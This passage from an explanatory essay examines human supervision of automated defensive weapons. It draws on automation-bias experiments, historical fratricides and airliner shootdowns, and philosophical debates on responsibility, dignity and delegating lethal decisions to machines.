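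A wider exclusion zone gives the officer more time. If boats have to stay 2,000 meters from the ship, the officer has about 80 seconds to respond when one crosses the line. Fewer innocent boats should cross it too, provided that the navy marks the line with buoys and announces it in languages local crews understand. The burden falls largely on people who fish there or need the port. Civilians who cross the line are still civilians, so crossing it can justify a request for human intervention or a warning, but not automatic fire. A floating barrier would help an anchored ship more, because it could stop both innocent and hostile boats without killing anyone.

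#### Warnings and maneuver

A warning burst takes perhaps 5 seconds, in which the boat covers 100 meters, but the boat's reaction can give the officer strong evidence of whether it is attacking. Suppose nine in ten innocent crews turn away and only one in ten attackers do. If a boat with a 0.7 probability of attacking keeps coming, that probability rises to about 0.95. If only half of innocent crews turn away, because the others panic or have jammed throttles, it rises to 0.81. Calling the boat by radio or sounding a horn is safer for the people aboard, and the defending crew can do both before the boat is close enough to require a request for human intervention.

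If a ship is already under way, steering directly away from the boat at 10 meters per second roughly doubles the officer's time, from 24 seconds to 47. The same maneuver gains about half a second against the missile. Turning away from the boat can also help the officer tell whether it is attacking, because an attacker will probably turn to follow, while a boat with a jammed throttle will probably carry on past. An anchored ship can't make this maneuver in 24 seconds, which is a reason not to anchor where small craft can approach quickly.

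#### Less harmful interceptors

Interceptors that fragment less reduce the harm from a mistaken or unavoidable shot, though they don't give operators more time. They are particularly useful for systems like Trophy, whose crews cannot answer a request before the rocket hits. They would do little to protect the captives on the boat, who are in danger from the gun's rounds and the explosives in the bow.

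#### Decisions before the attack

A commander can decide hours in advance on the gun's mode and area of fire, what it does by default if no one answers a request, and how many officers are on watch. These choices determine how much judgment is still possible when a boat approaches. A commander who expects ten boats and assigns one officer to answer requests has, in effect, already left most of the decisions to the default.

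Return fire at the rocket crew's courtyard is less urgent, so a request could usually wait for minutes while someone checked the school next door. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that is inherent, as when a missile is in flight, from time pressure that commanders create by pushing people to keep pace with a machine. They cite reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call in which an Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds on each AI-marked target in Gaza before authorizing a bombing. The warship's officer has about 20 seconds too because of the boat's speed, but commanders could have allowed more time for a planned strike.

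## How well have people performed when supervising such systems?

People who supervise automated systems sometimes accept a machine's output when it is wrong (automation bias) and sometimes disregard it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Experiments have found both errors, and both may have contributed to real shootdowns. These results don't provide an error rate for an officer supervising a defensive weapon, but they suggest that human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and that training and procedures make a considerable difference.

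### Giving way to a machine

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures in a row, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times without learning which answers were right. Participants did not know that the robot's answers were random.

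In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 percent. Their first answers were correct 72 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent. Accuracy in the second experiment fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing because participants were usually right at first and usually reversed their answers when the robot disagreed.

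The robot's appearance made little difference. A lifelike robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and even a machine that showed its answer in a text box led people to reverse theirs 65 percent of the time. A ship's console could presumably have a similar effect. More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies".

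Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure what they had just seen, and a person who has half forgotten a symbol can reasonably trust a machine that presumably recorded it. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The officer, however, can keep looking at the boat, which should make it easier to disagree with the machine. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

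Deference this strong would still make a human-intervention request much less useful. In the earlier boat example, the officer's judgment prevented a net 0.69 expected deaths, because the officer sometimes held fire when the gun would have fired. If two-thirds of the officers who would have held fire instead followed the gun's recommendation to fire, that benefit would fall to 0.23. A 0.8 probability of a timely answer would reduce it further to 0.18, only slightly more than the 0.14 expected deaths that waiting adds.

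#### Time limits

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that the survey attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that this was still under way.

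Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. That figure includes cases where the advice agreed with their first answer, so the rate must have been higher when it disagreed. They switched more often on hard rounds and when the adviser was well tested. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, so people do not defer only to machines.

The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25 percent, among people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is uncertain, however, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching also isn't always a mistake, so these estimates measure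 reliance on advice more directly than bias.

The effect of time is clearer in a test with a wider range of time limits. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of unfamiliar faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their answers on 17.7 percent of trials with the 2-second limit and 14.8 percent with the 10-second limit.

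The advice raised people's accuracy from 65 to 79 percent overall, but the system would have done better alone. People overruled many of its correct verdicts and failed to correct most of the wrong ones. When the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44 percent with a 2-second limit and 31 percent with a 10-second limit. The difference between the two limits wasn't statistically significant, and each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each. People who had been guessing were far more likely to adopt a wrong verdict than those who had been sure.

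The system's errors in this experiment were on pairs that the real software behind it had found hardest to classify, and people probably found many of them hard too. An officer adds most when the machine misses something that a person would notice at once, such as children in life jackets. The experiment included no mistakes of that kind, so its results don't show that the person should be removed.

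In all three studies, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and many still abandoned it. Asking the officer to judge the boat before seeing the software's assessment is therefore unlikely to be enough. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgments gave better results than either alone. One option for small craft is to let the gun fire only if the officer and the software independently judge the boat hostile. This would protect more innocent boats but also let through any attacker that either wrongly judged harmless.

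### Cadets and soldiers

Most of these participants had no relevant training. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the nine-country survey who had attended university.

The cadets did better. In rounds where the AI was wrong but the picture showed enough to find the right answer, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8 percent of the time and the others 18 percent. At the cadets' rate, the officer's judgment in the boat example would still prevent about 0.63 expected deaths. Cadets also paid more attention to whether an adviser was well tested than to whether it was human.

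It's unclear how much of this is due to military training. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the other group got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but the cadets may also have cared more about the task. They took the survey three years after the other group, for a small amount of course credit. Only 20 of their answers counted as automation bias, and none of the cadets had operated an air-defense system through a long night shift.

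The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the study seems to count nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 easy rounds with advice. The study's total is 516. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

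There is better evidence of algorithm aversion among serving personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's output reduced the aversion and made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers behind what appears to be the same study criticizes others for assuming without evidence that automation bias occurs in targeting.

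This seriously challenges the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. Their skepticism can protect civilians when the machine wrongly recommends a strike, but it could endanger them if soldiers were equally skeptical of a warning that civilians were present. Approving a planned strike in an experiment also differs from deciding what to do about a boat that may kill one's shipmates in 24 seconds.

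Commanders' tolerance for error, as well as individual bias, can lead operators to approve too many strikes. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, described operators approving targets within seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that account is probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, an operator could have followed the rules conscientiously and still approved a strike on the wrong person, because commanders had already decided how much error to allow.

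A machine's advice may hardly matter when people can see the situation clearly. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked participants to shoot or hold fire in simulated battlefield scenes. Some had software that labeled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants felt confident in what they saw. This fits the other experiments, in which people relied most on a machine when they were least sure of themselves. The boat is closer to the uncertain cases, since the purpose of the five visible figures on deck is unclear.

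#### Advice about whose lives to save

These experiments mostly test whether people can identify a target. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested advice on the moral choice itself. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation, 21 with a human assistant and 41 with a robot. They then had to divide the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. Saving every civilian would result in 6 million deaths, and saving every soldier would result in 4 million.

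The assistant first advised minimizing total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answer. The robot was about as influential as the human, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between them. The assistant then advised minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again, leaving 16 of the 30 back at their original answer. Because no group answered three times without advice, some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again.

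The result is more relevant to how the crew sets up the gun than to the last seconds before a shot. Officers deciding how many captives the gun may risk killing could be swayed by whichever argument they heard last. They would do better to hear the arguments for the ship and for the captives together before they decide, which is roughly what Tossell and colleagues recommend.

### Four fatal shootdowns

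Real crews have had far better training than most of these volunteers, and much more at stake. The following table lists the best-known cases in which real crews shot down an aircraft that posed no threat.

| Aircraft | Time to decide | Who or what fired | What the system showed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The captain of USS Vincennes authorized the launch | A climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code | 290 |
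| British Tornado, March 2003 | About 1 minute | A Patriot crew, apparently in approval mode | An anti-radar missile | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | No exact figure | Patriot in automatic mode, after an order to ready the launchers | A ballistic missile that did not exist | 1 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | About 10 seconds, according to an Iranian commander | The operator of a Tor missile unit | An aircraft coming from the wrong direction | 176 |

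In three of the four cases, a person had to decide to fire, so requiring human approval did not prevent the deaths. The machine's information was wrong in both Patriot cases but largely right aboard the Vincennes. In the Ukrainian case, the information was wrong because people had set up the equipment incorrectly.

#### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air-defense system described earlier, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio. When they heard no answer, they fired two missiles.

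The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, although crew members had told the captain it was descending toward the ship. One had also reported a military transponder code, probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport. Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, accepted that the crew had made mistakes but placed much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. The Navy did not punish the captain.

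The case has become a standard example of people failing to trust a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write more cautiously in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. The second description fits the investigation better. The crew would have had to notice the system's evidence to reject it, and the ship's large screens did not display altitude. Operators had to read it from smaller displays and report it during a gunfight.

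David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, later wrote that he had concluded the same aircraft was not a threat, and he was right. His ship was not fighting gunboats, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the Vincennes. Still, his judgment shows that the available information was good enough for the right decision. The captain of the Vincennes had about nine times as long as the officer watching the fast boat, but more time helps only if someone uses it to check the reports against the data.

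#### The two Patriot shootdowns

A Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait during the invasion of Iraq when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defense, killing both airmen.

A British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radar missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked a working link to its headquarters, which could have told it about friendly aircraft nearby. A crew member who doubted the computer had a minute to find evidence that it was wrong, and could not check with headquarters, the most obvious source.

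After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how their solution contributed to the next accident. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made the launchers ready. Then interference between radars produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire.

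There was no missile for the interceptor to hit, and it struck the F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

This accident is the most instructive one for designing requests for human intervention. The standby rule was meant to add human judgment, and formally it did, but it worked only if the officer remembered which mode each battery was in while under threat from an incoming missile. The same problem could arise on a warship if an officer could restore the gun's permission to fire at small craft without being shown that it would immediately hit a boat already inside the limit.

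Afterward, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Patriot launched no more missiles in that war, so there were no more mistakes. But its crews would have had little protection if another ballistic missile had come, and Hawley notes that it was lucky none did.

#### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Hours before this airliner left Tehran, Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defense crews were expecting retaliation. The authorities had not closed the airspace. Iran's investigation found that the crew of a Tor missile unit had moved the unit without correctly realigning its radar, so the directions it showed were off by more than 100 degrees. As a result, the airliner appeared to be approaching the city when it was climbing away from the airport.

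The operator tried to contact a command center but got no reply, and fired without the required permission. A second missile followed about half a minute later. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, sent accident investigators to Tehran, where they visited the crash site and examined the wreckage. Canada's forensic team also reviewed the evidence and found no sign that the attack was premeditated. It blamed Iran's civil and military leaders for the conditions that made the mistake possible, and criticized Iran's official account for leaving too much unexplained.

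The operator was supposed to hold fire if no reply came, but fired anyway. Operators are most likely to break such a rule when they believe that waiting will be fatal. A technical lock that prevents firing without permission would have saved the airliner, but it would also stop the unit from firing whenever an enemy jammed its communications.

#### More recent shootdowns

On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea as the jet returned to its carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second jet, which escaped. The ship had been defending against Houthi missiles and drones, and its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent, given the information available to the ship. It also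 cited poor situational awareness, problems with identification equipment, and too little training with the rest of the carrier group.

The Gettysburg had many more people and much better data links than the Patriot battery of 2003. Its crew still fired at friendly aircraft that crews on other ships knew were landing. More people and better data links evidently don't help if the relevant information doesn't reach the person deciding whether to fire.

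In March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. The first announcement did not establish how the mistake happened or what part automation played, so the incident adds little to the evidence about how well people supervise such systems.

All of these cases depended on whether the crew identified the target correctly. The airliners' passengers were not being used as shields, and the crews that fired did not think they were choosing between civilian lives and their own. The officer watching the fast boat may face that choice, knowing that captives are on deck. The shootdowns are good evidence of how crews misread a threat, but very weak evidence of how they would act after identifying one correctly and seeing civilians in the way.

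### Training and organization

Hawley traces the Patriot accidents to decisions that the Army made long before 2003. Engineers had adapted the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could be mistaken for missiles. Patriot operated in crowded airspace that included friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army therefore originally instructed operators not to use that mode.

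In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot's automatic mode seemed to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. After the 2003 accidents, a member of the Army's investigating team said the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

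The training encouraged people to follow the machine. Crews practiced fixed drills until they could do them quickly, and the Army certified them on that basis. They had little practice with ambiguous tracks or with deciding that the computer was wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

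The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before becoming really proficient. Crews in tests kept making the same kinds of mistake when something unexpected happened. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems, so he may be inclined to see later events as confirming his warning, although the 2003 accidents do match it closely. The Army may have improved its training since 2017.

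Hawley argues that when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who interfere too much could be as dangerous as those who interfere too little, so he does not conclude that people should approve every shot. He recommends training crews on difficult cases until they know when to trust the system. When the warship's crew practices against simulated boats, the gun's display should sometimes be wrong.

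#### Patriot and Aegis compared

Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities, and both can work in approval or veto mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them to show how much depends on the organization operating the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy involved several sailors in identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and Navy manuals included warnings that parts of the system could fail.

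Disasters have occurred both when crews relied on automation and when they relied on their own judgment. Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong, and in at least one of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed its mistaken identification. The crew of the Vincennes, trained to rely on their own judgment, misinterpreted correct information from their system. The 2024 mistake by the Gettysburg, another Navy ship, is further evidence that a human-centered approach doesn't eliminate the risk.

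The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents and the two systems have different jobs. Patriot often has to stop ballistic missiles that leave almost no time for discussion, while a cruiser usually watches aircraft for minutes. A fair test would require counts of the tracks each kind of crew had examined and the mistakes it had caught. The comparison does show that buying a system with a veto button does little to determine how its crew will use it, since two crews with the same button may have very different ideas about when they are supposed to press it.

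#### Bode and Watts's wider criticism

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) build on their catalogue of 28 air-defense systems by studying in detail four that had shot down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. One was the Buk missile system, which destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors whose tasks are "minimal but impossibly complex". They also argue that governments have accepted this reduced role without openly deciding to, and now treat it as a precedent for other weapons.

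Bode and Watts want the law to set three conditions for meaningful control at the moment of firing. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's assessment rather than just trust it. The officer watching the boat might meet the first condition through good training, and perhaps the second in 24 seconds. The third is harder to meet when the screen shows a score without the reasons for it.

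These conditions are a good checklist, and the Patriot accidents support them well. The broader claim is less secure. Bode and Watts selected their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often supervision works. When an operator correctly stops a launch, there is usually no wreckage or public inquiry. The accidents also weren't all clearly caused by automation. The Tor operator chose to fire without permission, and the crew of the Vincennes might have done better with more automation that clearly showed the aircraft was climbing.

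Like Amoroso and Tamburrini's ban on level 5, Bode and Watts's conditions would rule out Trophy if applied to each shot. Bode and Watts treat their conditions as a boundary that weapons should not cross. But the bad record they describe comes from systems that fire at aircraft, and it provides little reason to prohibit one that fires only at rockets.

### Soldiers at checkpoints

People also kill civilians by mistake when no automated system is involved. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have only a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, as in the earlier example of the accelerating car. In March 2010, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, told troops that they had shot an amazing number of people in such incidents and that, as far as he knew, none had proved to be a threat. The New York Times reported that shootings at checkpoints and from convoys had killed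 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer.

The death toll in Iraq was higher. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, went through leaked US military logs from 2004 to 2009 and counted about 680 civilians killed in checkpoint shootings and similar incidents. The true figure could be higher, because the soldiers involved wrote the reports and did not always learn what had happened to the people they shot.

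These figures show why it is misleading to compare an automated gun with an imaginary soldier who never panics. But they aren't an error rate, because they leave out the far larger number of cars that soldiers correctly let through and the bombers they failed to stop.

Experience in Iraq also suggests that commanders can reduce such deaths considerably without new technology. In 2006, Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, then the second most senior US commander there, had his staff investigate serious checkpoint shootings and pushed units to give drivers clearer warnings. He said the number of civilians killed this way had fallen from about one a day the year before to about one a week. Other conditions were also changing, so the new procedures may not explain the whole decline.

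## Can the decision be delegated to an algorithm at all?

Suppose engineers built a gun that could tell attackers from captives and fishermen as reliably as the best naval officers, and faster. Some people would want it on every warship, while others would still object to letting it fire on its own. In *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*, Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer and former UN expert on unlawful killings, separates whether machines can choose targets well from whether they should choose them at all. Anyone who objects only to the machines' mistakes should drop the objection once the mistakes become rare enough, but someone who thinks a machine should never kill a person has no reason to.

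### If machines make fewer mistakes

The best-known argument for delegation comes from Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor. He argues that frightened, angry or exhausted soldiers kill people they should have spared. If machines can do the same job with fewer wrongful deaths, armed forces ought to use them, because refusing would mean more people wrongly killed. Heyns took this argument seriously, noting in his 2013 United Nations report that armed forces might even have an obligation to use such machines, much as some human rights groups have argued that forces with "smart" bombs should use them in place of less precise ones.

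Heller, a professor of international law, defends Arkin's view of soldiers in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), arguing that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly under fire and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers fall well short of this. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The checkpoint shootings in Iraq and Afghanistan also support Heller's argument.

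But human failings don't show that a particular machine would do better. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. AI is improving fast enough to make that plausible, but a navy can't rely on that forecast when deciding whether to turn on a weapon it has today.

The comparison between the machine and an unaided soldier should also include officers assisted by the software. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to point to the same enemy. Ramos authorized fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but opposes leaving such decisions to AI in close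 combat. An officer would have time to use such help against the boat that turns toward the ship at 900 meters, but not against the rocket that arrives in 0.2 seconds.

#### Fewer deaths, but whose?

Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that autonomous weapons can be permissible, but that lowering the total number of deaths is not enough to make them so. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. A second policy nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people whose risk rises fivefold could reasonably object that they are being put in more danger to make everyone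 else safer.

Simpson and Müller then imagine a policy that eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which is unequal but leaves nobody worse off. They think autonomous weapons could work the same way. The weapons would remove the risk to one side's soldiers. Using them could be permissible if they also exposed the other side's civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and to as little as the technology allows.

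This is a better test for the ship's gun than a count of deaths. Suppose officers wrongly fire on 1 innocent boat in 10,000, whatever its type, and the gun wrongly fires on 1 in 20,000. If all the gun's mistakes involve low, overcrowded boats, and these make up a tenth of the traffic, the gun wrongly fires on 1 in 2,000 of them. Their passengers face five times the risk they would face from officers. A navy would therefore need to know the error rate for each type of boat as well as the average.

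### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow, a philosopher, asks who should face trial for the machine's act, and argues as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
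2. Programmers can't fairly answer for a machine's choices if they could neither predict nor control them.
3. The commander who sent the machine can't fairly answer for those choices either.
4. The machine can't answer for them, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow excludes existing automated weapons from this argument and treats them like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. The artillery comparison seems to fit Phalanx, because it uses only a few fixed criteria.

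Simpson and Müller think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and walks away is responsible if the learner crashes. A captain who lets an unpredictable gun fire at boats would likewise be responsible for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted which boat it would hit.

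This is convincing when someone has been reckless, but less so when everyone has been careful. Simpson and Müller accept that a "blameworthiness gap" can then arise. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and it collapses in the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. A drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug. Likewise, a government could approve a gun that was sure to sink an innocent boat occasionally, and everyone involved could do their job properly. The victims' families could claim compensation but would have nobody to blame. That is bleak, but an officer's honest mistake can leave them in the same position.

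Families may also want things other than punishment. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. After a wrongful shot at the boat, it might be impossible to convict anyone, but an officer could still explain the settings, a minister could answer to parliament, and the navy could accept a duty to prevent another such death. In a 2013 report, Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before using such weapons, and recording and reviewing every lethal use. These measures would help the officer explain the settings even if nobody deserved prison. Heyns later warned that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is, so the measures work best if the navy names a particular officer.

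The philosopher John Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can sometimes be desirable because it spares people the burden of tragic choices. An officer who would otherwise have to choose between captives and shipmates might welcome that. But the captives' families gain nothing from the officer's relief, and commanders who never bear that burden may do too little to prevent situations that require such choices.

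### Dignity

Some critics would object even if responsibility were clear. They hold that taking a life is so grave that only someone who can understand the value of life may decide to do it. Because no machine can, they argue, a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs that person, however accurate it is. Heyns described such a machine as "bloodless and without morality or mortality", and when presenting the 2013 report he warned that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (Asaro, 2012) proposes a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless people have determined that doing so is legitimate "in each and every case".

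More recently, Human Rights Watch has argued that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of a person's life because it is not alive. In a passage of its report quoted by Common Dreams, the organization says the concern about dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

Heller replies that these critics treat the weapon too much like a person. He argues that it doesn't decide anything but carries out rules given to it by people, who can understand the value of a life. Sparrow partly concedes this in *Robots and respect* (2016), accepting that the strongest version of the dignity argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If people are using the robot to kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention. Sparrow thinks that is still enough to justify a ban. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) counters that the difference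 between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. An artillery shell doesn't understand the value of a life either, and the gunner may never see the people it kills.

Sparrow has a point about convention. Funeral customs vary between cultures, but ignoring them can still be a real insult to the dead. If most people came to see death by algorithm as degrading, that would be a reason to avoid it, though perhaps not a strong enough one to accept more deaths.

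The dignity argument also fits the fast boat poorly, because the captives on board would die as a side effect of stopping it. The argument better fits a sentry gun that picks out a person to shoot, the kind of weapon that Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls on states to prohibit. Germany's constitutional court thought that shooting down a hijacked airliner would treat the passengers as objects, even if officials and a pilot made the decision. By that standard, having an officer fire would not make the captives' deaths more dignified. An officer does give the captives some consideration that a gun can't if he or she has looked at them and thought about their lives, rather than pressing "fire" out of habit after two seconds.

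### Judgment and the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that acting well in war takes moral judgment, which nobody can reduce to a list of rules. They conclude that machines, which can only follow rules, can't be relied on to act well.

A gun doesn't need rules for all of morality. "Destroy incoming rockets" is a sound instruction for Trophy in open country, and "never fire automatically at a boat with people on deck" could be one for the warship. The objection that machines only follow rules is much stronger against a gun that has to decide for itself whether five deaths are excessive. It is less convincing against newer AI, which learns from examples and can respond sensibly to cases that no programmer described, but this also makes it harder for a crew to predict what the gun will do.

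The other argument applies even to a machine that always does the right thing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war in order to kill people of the ethnicity he hates. He obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets, but something still seems wrong with sending him, because he acts for terrible reasons. The argument extends this concern to machines because they don't act for moral reasons at all.

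The racist soldier is disturbing partly because he might murder civilians if he thought he could get away with it. That is a worry about reliability, and testing could reduce it in a machine. If the worry is purely about reasons, it seems more natural to examine the reasons of the people who use the machine. Nobody minds that a smoke alarm doesn't care about the people it protects. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow, like Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, has an incoherent picture of a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the gun doesn't really decide, the reasons that matter are those of the officers who set it up.

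Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat their objections as strong reasons against such weapons, not as absolute prohibitions. A large enough reduction in wrongful deaths could therefore outweigh these objections.

### Mercy that the law doesn't require

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that a machine could follow the law of war better than a soldier. They still object to delegating the decision, because the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires it, which leaves soldiers free to spare someone they could lawfully kill. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target has no such freedom. Replacing soldiers with these machines would therefore remove a restraint that the law assumes exists, and the machines could use all the force the law permits against every target, all the time.

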